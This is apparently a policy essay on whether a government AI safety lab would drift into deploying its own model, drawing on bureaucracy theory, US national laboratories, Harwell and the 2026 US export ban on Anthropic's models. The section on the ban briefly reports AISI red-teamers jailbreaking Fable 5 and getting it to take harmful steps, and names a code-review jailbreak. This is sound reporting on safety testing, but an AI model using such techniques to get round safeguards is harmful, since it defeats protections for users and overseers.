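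Senior officials put their energy into bureau-shaping, which means turning their workplace into one they like. They want interesting policy work close to ministers, a small group of able colleagues and very little routine management, so they hand routine services to other organisations. British governments did this on a large scale from 1988, when the Next Steps programme began to move service work out of ministries and into separate agencies.

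In a safety lab, the interesting work is research and advice to ministers, and the routine work is dealing with passwords, outages and complaints. Senior staff who think as Dunleavy describes might well enjoy launching a pilot, especially if the prime minister's office was the first user, but they would enjoy running it much less by the third year. They would then want to hand the service over, with the risk that nobody would want to take it.

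Budget incentives also give the lab's leaders little reason to run a service for all officials. A lab that spends most of its grant on its own researchers has a large core budget, and Dunleavy thought such bureaus had the most reason to seek growth. But the service would add a computing bill paid to a data-centre company. The total budget would look impressive, but little of the increase would benefit the lab's leaders.

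Dollery and Hamburger tested both theories on the Australian federal government between 1982–83 and 1991–92. Most bureaus should have grown under Niskanen's theory, while under Dunleavy's the government should have broken up into small policy units, with service work done elsewhere. They used staff numbers as their main measure of size because accounting changes had made budgets hard to compare.

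Neither theory fit the data well. The number of bureaus rose from 142 to 163, while total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000. Average staff grew by 17% among the 72 medium-sized bureaus that lasted the whole decade, which gives Niskanen's theory some support. Only 15 of the 67 new bureaus clearly came from splitting policy work from delivery, which is weak support for Dunleavy's. The share of core spending in a bureau's budget did not predict whether it grew.

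The politics fitted better. Labor governments held office throughout, and staff moved into tax, regulation and benefit payments while defence and internal services shrank. Dollery and Hamburger concluded that both theories probably overstate what officials can get for themselves. The evidence covers one country over one decade, and staff counts are a poor guide to which tasks a bureau took on. Still, it is a good reason not to explain everything an agency does by what its managers want.

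### When the original goal runs out

An organisation may also take on a new task because it has finished the old one. The sociologist David Sills studied this in *The Volunteers* (1957), using the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity most Americans knew by its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. When the vaccine proved effective in 1955, the foundation had thousands of local chapters and a famous name, but polio was about to disappear.

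Sills interviewed volunteers and found that many already valued the organisation for more than polio. He expected it to find another purpose, which sociologists call goal succession. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, as he had expected. Sills also knew of cases that had gone badly. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, lost its cause when the federal government introduced Social Security, and its remaining clubs gradually turned to holding social evenings.

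A charity can change its purpose if its board and donors agree, whereas a public lab needs ministers to agree. The comparison with a safety lab is also imperfect because nobody expects AI risk to be nearly eliminated, as polio was. But a lab's particular job could end much sooner than the risk does. Companies might stop giving it access, a regulator might take over testing, or its research model might fall so far behind the frontier that experiments on it reveal little about current systems. The lab would still have computing power, data and a team that knows how to train and run models, and its ageing model would still be capable of routine work such as drafting letters. The American nuclear weapons laboratories had a comparable problem when the Cold War ended.

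If goal succession is the main force, the danger of drift comes late. A lab with plenty of urgent safety work would show little interest in users, but the same people might propose a service five years later, so the lab's early behaviour would be a poor guide to what it does later.

### Tasks that ministers impose

Agencies often get new tasks without being consulted, whereas all of these theories start with what the agency wants. According to Wikisum, a site of study notes, one of Wilson's basic constraints on government agencies is that they must serve goals they did not choose. The FBI avoided drug cases for decades, but began to work on them after the attorney general gave it authority over them in 1982.

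The safety labs have already had several such orders, including those telling AISI's predecessor to stop working on public-service pilots and AISI to stop working on bias. CAISI's experience fits the money theory especially badly. If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI several times more work than Congress paid for, which a bureau that traded output for budget would not have accepted.

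Ministers might impose a service on a lab because it already has a model and people who understand it, while a new agency would take a year or two to set up. A tool used by 50,000 officials also gives ministers more to announce than a paper on deceptive models usually does. But governments often set up a new body for a new job. In the Australian study, 23 of the 67 new bureaus existed to carry out wholly or largely new functions. A lab that didn't want to run a service could reasonably suggest setting up a new body instead.

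### Rewarding what can be counted

A minister can also pull a lab towards serving users without ordering anything, by praising and funding the results that are easy to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this happens. It starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test didn't measure.

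In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort becomes more burdensome as they do more. They put effort into each task until the reward for a little more would only just make up for the added burden. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a bigger reward for one leads the worker to do more of it, which makes work on the others more burdensome, so the employer gets less of them.

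Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let e₁ be a lab's effort on serving users and e₂ its effort on safety research, and let the cost of that effort be

½e₁² + ½e₂² + 0.5e₁e₂.

The last term makes the tasks compete. At the lab's best choice, e₁ + 0.5e₂ equals the reward for users served, and e₂ + 0.5e₁ equals the reward for research. If both rewards are 0.2, the lab puts 0.133 into each task. If the reward for users rises to 0.4 and the reward for research stays at 0.2, effort on users triples to 0.4 and effort on research falls to zero.

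Research has fallen in this example even though its reward hasn't changed and nobody has turned against it. Total effort has risen from 0.267 to 0.4, so a minister would see people working harder. To get research back to 0.133 while keeping the higher reward for users, the funder would have to raise the reward for research from 0.2 to 0.3. That is hard because the funder can't easily tell how much good research it is getting. It can count papers, but that measure is open to the same complaint the teachers' critics made about test scores.

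The drop to zero comes from the numbers I chose and is not a forecast. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some of their work and will do some of it without a bonus. Researchers at a safety lab mostly took the job because they care about the subject, and the 0.2 reward for research can include that interest as well as money or promotion. A more serious question is whether the two tasks compete. If serving users made research easier, for example by supplying data on how models fail in real offices, the last term in the cost would be negative. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, raising the reward for serving users from 0.2 to 0.4 would increase research effort from 0.4 to 0.533.

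Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an essential part of a job can't be measured, it can be best to pay a flat wage with no bonuses, even if another part of the job is easy to measure. In their example, a builder offered a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time would earn it by skimping on care and attention. By the same logic, if the lab's tasks do compete, a funder that mainly wants safety research should give the lab a fixed grant and keep user numbers out of its targets.

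The other remedies concern which tasks people are given. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict side activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For a government, this means barring the lab from deploying its model, or handing deployment to an operator with its own staff and targets. Neither remedy assumes that the lab's managers are greedy or devious, so both are easier to propose to them.

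The evidence for the model comes from business. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. Government labs don't pay commission. Their rewards are next year's grant, a promotion or a minister's attention, which are less closely tied to measured results. These incentives would therefore probably move a lab more slowly and weakly than in the example, though in the same direction.

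### How to tell which theory is right

All of these theories are compatible with a lab running a service for officials, so the service alone would not show which theory is right. The theories differ on how the lab gets there, and much of that would show up in budget bids, letters and staff records.

| What outsiders might find | Theory it fits | Theory it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The lab bids for money to run a service before any department has asked for one | Budget-maximising | Autonomy; bureau-shaping |
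| The lab wants the service only if it can spend the leftover money as it likes | Discretionary budget | Total budget |
| The lab turns down a well-funded service because companies would object | Autonomy | Both budget theories |
| The lab designs a pilot, then asks another body to run it | Bureau-shaping | Total budget |
| Interest in users appears only after testing work dries up | Goal succession | A constant appetite for growth |
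| A minister's instruction comes first and the lab argues against it | Imposed tasks | Both budget theories |
| Research hours fall soon after a user target appears | Multitask incentives | The view that the two tasks help each other |

Niskanen and Wilson disagree most sharply. If a lab were offered a large, permanent budget to serve civil servants under the supervision of a minister's office, Niskanen's original theory predicts that it would accept, while Wilson's predicts that it would try to avoid the task. On Dunleavy's theory, senior officials would welcome the contact with the minister but try to pass the service to another organization.

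Imposed tasks are harder to identify than the table suggests, because a lab that wants to run a service can arrange to be asked. Its director can mention the model to a friendly minister, who then writes to request the service, and the official record begins with that letter. A lab under pressure can also bid enthusiastically for a task it does not want. Interviews with former staff would help more than the official record in identifying which tasks were imposed.

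The multitask effect can occur whatever managers want, so testing for it requires a different sort of evidence. That evidence would be a change in how researchers spend their time after they are given a target, compared with a similar team that has none. A lab with two sites, or two labs in different countries, might happen to provide this comparison.

A government could test why its lab wants to run a service. It could give the lab permission, require it to spend all of the service's funding on the service, and tell it that another agency is willing to take the model instead. If the lab still wanted to keep the service, its choice would be hard to explain by spare money or a taste for interesting work, and Niskanen's original theory would look more plausible than it has for decades. If the lab were relieved to hand the model over, the government would know, before any official came to depend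 on the tool, that the lab did not want to run the service.

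## What do research laboratories do when their funding is in doubt?

A laboratory that may lose its budget has to offer something to whoever might fund it, so these periods show what research managers will do for money. The fullest record comes from the American national laboratories after the Cold War. The Department of Energy owned nine large ones and paid universities and companies to run them. Together they had more than 50,000 employees and about $6 billion a year, according to *National Laboratories Need Clearer Missions and Better Management* (1995), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Three of the nine, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, had spent decades designing the country's nuclear weapons, but by 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, they were designing no new ones.

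### A lost purpose and a steady budget

The weapons laboratories' total funding had barely changed by 1993. *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, puts it at $3.43 billion in 1988 and $3.42 billion in 1993, both in 1993 dollars. Spending on nuclear weapons research and testing fell by 22%, from $1.25 billion to $0.98 billion, and about $82 million of the 1993 figure was for joint work with industry. Funding for other work made up the difference, especially for cleaning up the waste from 50 years of making weapons.

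The laboratories' future budgets were under threat. In February 1992 George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, proposed cutting the budget for nuclear weapons research and testing by about half over four years. Under his plan, Livermore would have become a civilian laboratory. Members of the Congress that began in 1995 introduced bills to cut laboratory staff by a third or more and to set up a closure commission like the one that was shutting military bases.

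Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory that had made uranium for the first atomic bombs, faced a milder version of this problem thirty years earlier. Its director, Alvin Weinberg, held seminars where senior staff looked for national problems that suited their skills. The laboratory took up desalination, civil defence, large-scale biology and environmental research. Between 1960 and 1974, the share of Oak Ridge's money from agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission rose from zero to 15%. But no new sponsor paid as generously or interfered as little as the commission had, and the grand programmes shrank into sets of small projects. When budgets tightened, the biology went back to the National Institutes of Health, which already had its own biology laboratories.

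### Paying laboratories to work with firms

Congress had urged the laboratories since 1980 to pass technology to industry, with little effect. In 1989 all the Energy Department's laboratories together had about $5 billion in funding and earned about $900,000 in royalties. The weapons laboratories had little reason to look for customers in the 1980s, when their military funding grew by nearly 60%.

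That changed around 1990, when their leaders saw that defence work would shrink. A 1989 law had also let them sign cooperative research and development agreements, under which a laboratory and a firm work on a project together and usually share the cost. From 1991 Congress set aside money for the laboratories' share. Hundreds of firms applied, partly because many were deep in debt and wanted someone to share the risk of long projects.

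GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) tracked the results at the 12 most active laboratories. The table's money column covers only the largest fund, which was for weapons laboratories and factories. The other columns count agreements active in each financial year.

| Year | Money set aside ($ million) | Joint research agreements | Projects for outside clients who paid in full | Agreements to use laboratory facilities |
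|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 49 | 194 | 350 | 252 |
| 1993 | 141 | 426 | 358 | 421 |
| 1994 | 206 | 762 | 367 | 496 |
| 1995 | 214 | 1,088 | 424 | 672 |
| 1996 | 100 | 1,111 | 604 | 859 |
| 1997 | 59 | 960 | 813 | 1,076 |
| 1998 | 56 | 838 | 917 | 1,271 |
| 1999 | 43 | 841 | 1,126 | 1,499 |
| 2000 | 15 | 800 | 1,355 | 1,667 |
| 2001 | 0 | 606 | 1,527 | 2,018 |

The number of joint agreements rose while the subsidy lasted and fell after it ended. Research managers mostly refused to replace the subsidy from their own budgets because they doubted that the partnerships did much for nuclear weapons or basic science. Oak Ridge went from 256 joint agreements to 79 in one year. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory had never received the subsidy, but working with industry was part of its sponsor's mission, and its agreements grew from 14 in 1996 to 21 in 2001.

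Work for paying clients kept growing after the subsidy ended. Non-federal clients spent $31 million on it in 1992 and $147 million in 2001. Managers at several laboratories told GAO that the subsidised projects had helped them start working with companies, some of which came back as paying clients. Companies also had reason to pay because they could usually keep the rights to any invention. The laboratories benefited less scientifically from this work than from the subsidised projects, since it had to be consistent with their mission but didn't have to advance it, and their scientists seldom worked closely with the client's.

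### The objections of 1995

In January 1995 GAO reported that the nine laboratories had no clearly defined missions, which earlier reviewers had complained about since at least 1983. The weapons laboratories were spending less than half their budgets on nuclear weapons. GAO's panel of outside experts thought that helping industry was a legitimate job for the laboratories, but several members wanted it to grow out of the other missions and not become the central one. One laboratory manager expected that a laboratory that did only technology transfer would be out of business in five years.

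A task force led by Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, was blunter. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), came out five days after GAO's. The task force wanted the laboratories to stick to national security, energy, the environment and the basic science behind these, rather than play the "extraordinarily broad role" in the nation's research that they and the department seemed to believe they could. It found their search for new missions ironic when so much of the old work remained, and thought it unrealistic for them to maintain their size by finding new missions. It also dismissed as a myth the idea that they could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries. Many firms had signed up partly because the government was paying much of the cost.

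Galvin's task force noticed that a joint project between a laboratory and a firm could continue after its research was done. During the project, federal money paid for the laboratory's share of the work. Once the research was over, the firm would have to pay the full cost of any further help, and many firms would prefer to take the work back. The laboratory therefore had a reason to continue under the old agreement into product development. A safety lab with a subsidised pilot of its own model would face much the same temptation.

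The department's measures of success made this worse. Its officials often judged laboratories by how fast they signed new agreements, which Galvin's group criticised because signing an agreement doesn't show that it produced results. The Department of Energy's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* proposed measuring one partnership programme partly by the number of small businesses helped. GAO's *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* reported in 1994 that officials had also wanted headquarters to approve agreements centrally, partly because the attention would help justify further funding. In the multitask model, countable results like these draw effort away from research that is hard to measure. In 2009 GAO found that the department still couldn't tell whether its technology transfer was effective.

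It is less clear who wanted the broad role in the first place. Galvin's group accused the laboratories of "excessive scrambling" for new missions. But AIP's magazine, *Physics Today*, reported at the time that the group had listened to complaints from laboratory directors and had opposed the Clinton administration's plan to push the laboratories into industrial partnerships. The Senate was also pushing for partnerships, and in 1993 it passed a bill that would have made the laboratories spend 20% of their budgets on them, with industry and universities as partners. Most likely, directors accepted industrial work to keep their staff and facilities, and would probably have preferred the same money for physics.

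Laboratories can also influence the people who judge them. Oak Ridge's managers feared closure, so they rehearsed before a mock version of Galvin's panel and listed ten "core competencies". According to *The Galvin Commission*, the laboratory's own history of the episode, Oak Ridge's director expected the review to be an opportunity because earlier committees had ended up promoting the laboratories.

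### Back to nuclear weapons, with other sponsors

Galvin's main proposal, to transfer the laboratories to one or more independent non-profit corporations, was not adopted. AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) records that Butler Derrick, a former congressman on the advisory board, told his colleagues they were dreaming if they expected Congress to hand over $6 billion and let the laboratories do as they liked. The department's 1997 reply, *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, rejected both the corporate model and the closure bills.

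After the United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, the weapons laboratories got a new version of their old job, which was to check without nuclear tests that ageing warheads would still work. This work, called stockpile stewardship, relies on supercomputer simulations, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of stored warheads. In 1995 President Bill Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories for it. Their 1998 budgets came to about $3.5 billion, slightly less than in 1993 after inflation.

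Stewardship gave the weapons laboratories a central purpose again, and they dropped much of the industrial work. Their joint agreements fell by more than 60% after the special fund ended. They still did some work other than weapons, though. In 1997 about $1 billion of the nine laboratories' money came from outside the Energy Department, mostly from other federal agencies. That October, GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) reported that everyone wanted the laboratories to have a sharper focus but that they still lacked one.

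A funder can bring a laboratory back to its core work by paying for that work. This had already happened in the 1980s, when the weapons laboratories dropped some of their energy research as military funding returned. But it is easier when there is a task that only the laboratory can do, and the nuclear test moratorium happened to create one. A safety lab that lost its testing work might not get a comparable task.

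### Harwell and the Alan Turing Institute

Harwell, Britain's main civil nuclear research laboratory, went much further towards serving customers. By the mid-1960s Britain had chosen its next type of power reactor and needed fewer people to research new ones. Harold Wilson's Labour government wanted state scientists to help industry modernise. The Science and Technology Act 1965 allowed the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Harwell, to work outside nuclear energy when a minister required it. Walter Marshall, Harwell's director from 1968, enthusiastically sold firms contract research in fields such as ceramics and testing metal parts for hidden cracks.

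Engineering companies subscribed to Harwell's Heat Transfer and Fluid Flow Service and used its design data and computer programs to design industrial equipment. This is a fair equivalent of deployment, because the companies were using a research laboratory's product for their ordinary work.

Over about thirty years, Harwell gave up its place as a publicly funded research laboratory. In 1986 the government made the Atomic Energy Authority a trading fund, which had to cover its costs from what customers paid. In 1996 ministers sold the commercial side as a company, AEA Technology. Marshall could hardly have foreseen this in 1968. But once a laboratory earns much of its income from customers, a government that wants to save money can reasonably ask why it should own the laboratory.

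The Alan Turing Institute faced a more direct threat. It is a charity that universities helped to found, so ministers cannot simply give it orders, but it relied heavily on a government grant of £100 million over five years. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to refocus on defence, national security and sovereign capability (skills and systems that Britain controls itself). Kyle also suggested changing the institute's leadership and reviewing its longer-term funding.

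The institute offered Kyle most of what he wanted. It promised more defence and security work, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave. By October it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit the new direction. Staff had also complained to the charity regulator about how leaders ran the institute and warned that it might collapse.

Kyle's threat narrowed the institute's work, whereas financial pressure had broadened Harwell's. It also brought the institute closer to people with operational jobs, who may eventually want working tools as well as papers. So far, mainly the institute's research topics and sponsors have changed. One letter from Kyle was enough to cause this because the institute had no other funder large enough to replace the government.

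### What AISI and CAISI have to show for their money

AISI is in a much stronger financial position than any of these laboratories were. It has the conditional promise of steady funding until the end of the decade and the extra £120 million of October 2026, which is nearly twice its current annual budget. No Act of Parliament protects this funding, so a chancellor could withdraw it, but at present AISI has no financial reason to look for users.

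AISI's case for funding rests on the dangers of AI. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. It also reported the government's argument that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks. Ministers put another £100 million into a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, so even closely related safety work went to a new body. But HM Treasury announced AISI's money as part of a package that was also meant to spread the benefits of AI to "every postcode" and help British AI firms grow. If a later chancellor wanted every item in such a package to show economic results, AISI would have few to offer.

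The AI Security Institute's featured work is research, including a finding that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its stated aims and results don't include user numbers or savings, which is reassuring.

CAISI has less money, about $15 million for 2026 including part of a loan, and weaker terms. The House bill that Roll Call reported on would authorise more, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, shares a spending bill with the Justice Department and several science agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in all and warns that the 2030 census will need a lot more. CAISI's 2026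 appropriation of up to $10 million would be roughly one eight-thousandth of the $81 billion, so small that Congress could easily protect it or cut it with little objection.

CAISI's published record consists largely of completed evaluations and signed agreements with developers. Galvin's group disliked inputs of this kind, though an evaluation is at least a finished piece of work. CAISI's headline measures do not include user numbers or savings, and the closest it has is field research on how much more people get done with AI at work. If Congress began to ask how much CAISI was saving taxpayers, those studies would be the obvious source for an answer, and a wider trial would produce a larger estimate of savings.

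A shortage of money would more likely push CAISI into paid testing. NIST, its parent agency, has long taken outside income. In 1992 NIST's laboratories received $144 million from the Commerce Department, and money from other agencies and companies brought the total to about $450 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. CAISI could charge departments for evaluating the models they plan to buy, or charge developers for tests, without needing a model of its own. Charging developers would damage its independence.

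### New sponsors more often than new users

Most of the work the American laboratories took on would not count as deployment if a safety lab did it. For a safety lab, a joint research agreement would be a shared experiment with an AI company. A facility agreement would let approved outside scientists use the research model, as visiting physicists use an accelerator. Work for a paying client might be a set of tests for a ministry. These three kinds of work accounted for most of the growth, so the record is good evidence that a threatened safety lab would look for new sponsors and topics, but fairly weak evidence that it would open its model to officials.

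Laboratory scientists did serve some end users by giving small businesses technical help, such as spending a few days fixing a fault in a manufacturing process. The 12 laboratories had 746 agreements to provide such help in 1995 but only 246 in 2001, after the special funds had shrunk. Most of the small firms couldn't pay for the help themselves, and the laboratories mostly didn't continue it for free. Two laboratories accounted for more than two-thirds of the remaining agreements, and both had found other public money, in Sandia's case through tax relief from the state of New Mexico.

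A weapons laboratory like Los Alamos had very little that an ordinary office could use, and each small business it helped needed a scientist's time. A safety lab with a frontier model, however, would already own something that officials wanted, and extra users would cost it fairly little. Harwell's subscription service may therefore be a better comparison than Los Alamos, because Harwell's software could serve another company without a new research project.

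These cases also leave out laboratories that closed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied the weapons laboratories' options, lost its funding in 1995 and shut down. It had about 140 staff, closer to AISI's size than to Sandia's 8,450. Large laboratories support local economies and have backing in Congress, which gives them time to find new work. A small safety lab in serious trouble might close or merge into another agency before it could find any users.

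The American figures suggest that a special fund for adoption is a particular risk. Suppose ministers paid a safety lab to run pilots of its model in government departments, as Congress paid the laboratories to work with firms. The lab would probably run a lot of pilots. When the fund ended, it would drop many of them, but some departments would like the tool enough to pay for it from their own budgets, and the lab would keep serving them without ministerial funding for that work.

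## How do sovereign-AI ambitions bear on a safety lab?

A lab with a secure budget could still come under pressure to deploy its model if ministers decided that the country needed one. Ministers who think this way usually talk about sovereign AI, a state's ability to build, run or secure AI without foreign consent. In Britain the argument was fairly abstract until June 2026, when the American government became the first to use export controls to shut down an AI service already in use.

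### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, with tighter safeguards that AISI had helped to test. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, posted that day that he and a colleague had broken through the safeguards within hours of getting access. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* reports that after two more days of work, they could sometimes get Fable to take several harmful steps in a row.

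On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same.

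AISI's jailbreak may have been unrelated to the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had called senior officials about a different jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers had found.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the White House for a British exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was no chance of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access to the model overnight. The order also covered people defending allied countries' networks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even parts of the US National Security Agency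 lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One (2026) reported, though the agency may still have had older versions.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that these were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day but kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations.

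AISI apparently lost access along with everyone else. Coleman and Lawrence wrote afterwards that the controls had cut it off. While the ban was still in force, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said that AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried Washington. All three are outside commentators, but the order's wording supports them because AISI belongs to a foreign government, and Anthropic had turned the models off anyway.

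### Testing with Washington's permission

The ban was short, but AISI's access stayed uncertain for months. Anthropic let similar American organisations test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, but not AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left AISI out. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

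The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the models they launched on 22 September from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

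AISI lost and regained access to new models twice in four months, and the US government made the decision both times. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement a system of patronage, which seems fair because American companies give AISI access voluntarily and their government can tell them not to.

### One model for two purposes

Within days of the June order, the minister, Narayan, said the ban showed the need for "sovereign AI capability" at home (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). On this view, Britain needs a fallback model that hospitals, departments and network defenders could use if a foreign government cut off their usual supplier.

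The same events support the case for a research model. A safety lab that studies only other people's models can suddenly lose access to them. A lab that had trained its own could have continued its experiments through June and September.

Both arguments are weaker than they first look, for different reasons. A home-made research model could not have replaced Mythos 5.1 in AISI's tests, because AISI can only find out what Mythos 5.1 can do by testing it directly. A home-made model would protect the lab's basic research, but not the testing that takes up much of AISI's time.

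One difficulty for the fallback argument is that Anthropic's other models and those of other companies kept working throughout the ban. An official who used Fable 5 to summarise reports could have gone back to an earlier model and would probably have noticed little difference. SC Media UK reports that the White House later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, also a new model, to a small number of approved partners. In both cases the US government restricted the newest and most capable systems. Losing access to them matters a great deal to a safety lab and to people defending networks, but much less to an office that drafts letters. A broader cut-off would be far more serious for ordinary services, but it has not happened.

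Still, a minister who accepted both arguments would soon ask why the state should train two models. Most of the cost of a large model goes into the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous amount of text and code. A shorter, cheaper second stage then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The state could therefore build two models from a single first stage, giving researchers a model without safeguards and officials a model with them. The lab could still object that a research model is unfit for a tax office, but that would only be a reason not to share the second stage.

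Computing needs push in the same direction. To be useful in a ban, a fallback needs enough chips to serve everyone who would suddenly depend on it. If bans like June's came once a year, this reserve would be needed for 18 days and sit idle for the other 347, which a treasury would object to. The obvious use for the idle time is research, so a safety lab's computers start to look like a good place to keep the reserve.

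A fallback also has to work on the day it is needed. Departments would have to connect the lab's model to their systems, clear it for sensitive data and check that their staff could use it, then repeat this each time the model changed. They would need regular rehearsals in which officials used the model for real work. These rehearsals would in effect be pilots, and like pilots they could continue after they had served their purpose. It is hard to keep a fallback ready unless people use it in normal times, which would mean the lab had already deployed its model.

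Satellite navigation is a useful comparison. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because America could deny others the GPS signal, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. Europe put Galileo into regular use rather than keeping it in reserve, and most new phones use it alongside GPS every day.

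### Who is building the sovereign models

The British government had started spending on sovereign AI before the June order, funding companies and computing projects. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state venture fund, invests in British start-ups and offers them up to a million hours of time on advanced chips. That is generous for a start-up, but it equals less than eight days' use of Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 such chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a model it released in December 2024.

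The larger sum is for hardware. In the week before the order, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched a £1.1 billion plan that includes £750 million for a supercomputer, due in 2030, and £400 million for specialised chips. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes the ban as "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". That slightly overstates the case, given how much else stayed online. The supercomputer would also arrive too late to help with a ban in 2027.

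Cosine, a private London start-up that makes AI coding tools, is building Lumen Sovereign, the British model closest to a fallback. On 8 June, four days before the American order, it announced a coalition of large organisations to help design the model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) lists members including BAE Systems, BT, HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute, which ministers had pressed the year before to take up sovereign capability. AISI is not a member. Vodafone's business arm joined in July, and Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* lists government departments, defence and healthcare among the intended customers. Customers could run Lumen on their own machines without an internet connection, so no foreign government could switch it off remotely.

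Cosine is training Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI with computing awarded by the state's Sovereign AI programme. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* sets out a plan to enlarge the model to a trillion parameters, with about 49 billion active at a time, in the third quarter of 2026, and then to train it on long coding tasks. Coalition members would get early access in the fourth quarter, and the commercial launch would follow in the first quarter of 2027. In late November 2026 Cosine still described the model as planned. Nobody outside the company can yet say how good it is, and training aimed mostly at software may not produce the best tool for a benefits office.

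South Korea and India have also left most model development to others. South Korea wants a security model for its public sector. For its main national programme, the science ministry relies on companies, and in August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to cut them to two by 2027. The country's AI Safety Institute, part of a state-funded electronics research institute, led none of the teams.

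India is pushing for domestic models in critical sectors. In April 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large national model with subsidised computing. The mission also supports BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. India's safety institute is a network of universities and other partners that does research and testing, and building a national model is not its job. The boundary between safety research and model-building is probably less strict in India than in Britain, because the same university could join the safety network and also help train a model for the state.

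In all three countries, then, a body other than the safety institute builds the national model. This is decent evidence that governments don't automatically think of a safety lab when they want a sovereign model. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with a lab that already had a model, because none of these institutes has trained a frontier model that a minister could ask for.

### The case against a state-built fallback

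The British government did not propose a sovereign frontier lab when asked about one in February 2026. It pointed instead to its investment in computing, its support for national champions (home-grown companies it hopes will become world leaders) and access to foreign models. By June, that access looked much less secure.

Many people outside government also doubt that Britain should try. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (March 2026) calls a sovereign British equivalent a mistake because Britain can't match American or Chinese spending at the frontier. The institute would rather adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download, for public services and fields such as health. A new Open-Source AI Lab, grown out of the government's Incubator for AI, would do this work, with AISI as one of several outside partners. This would keep testing and development more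 separate than the institute's 2023 plan for Sentinel, which would have both tested and designed models.

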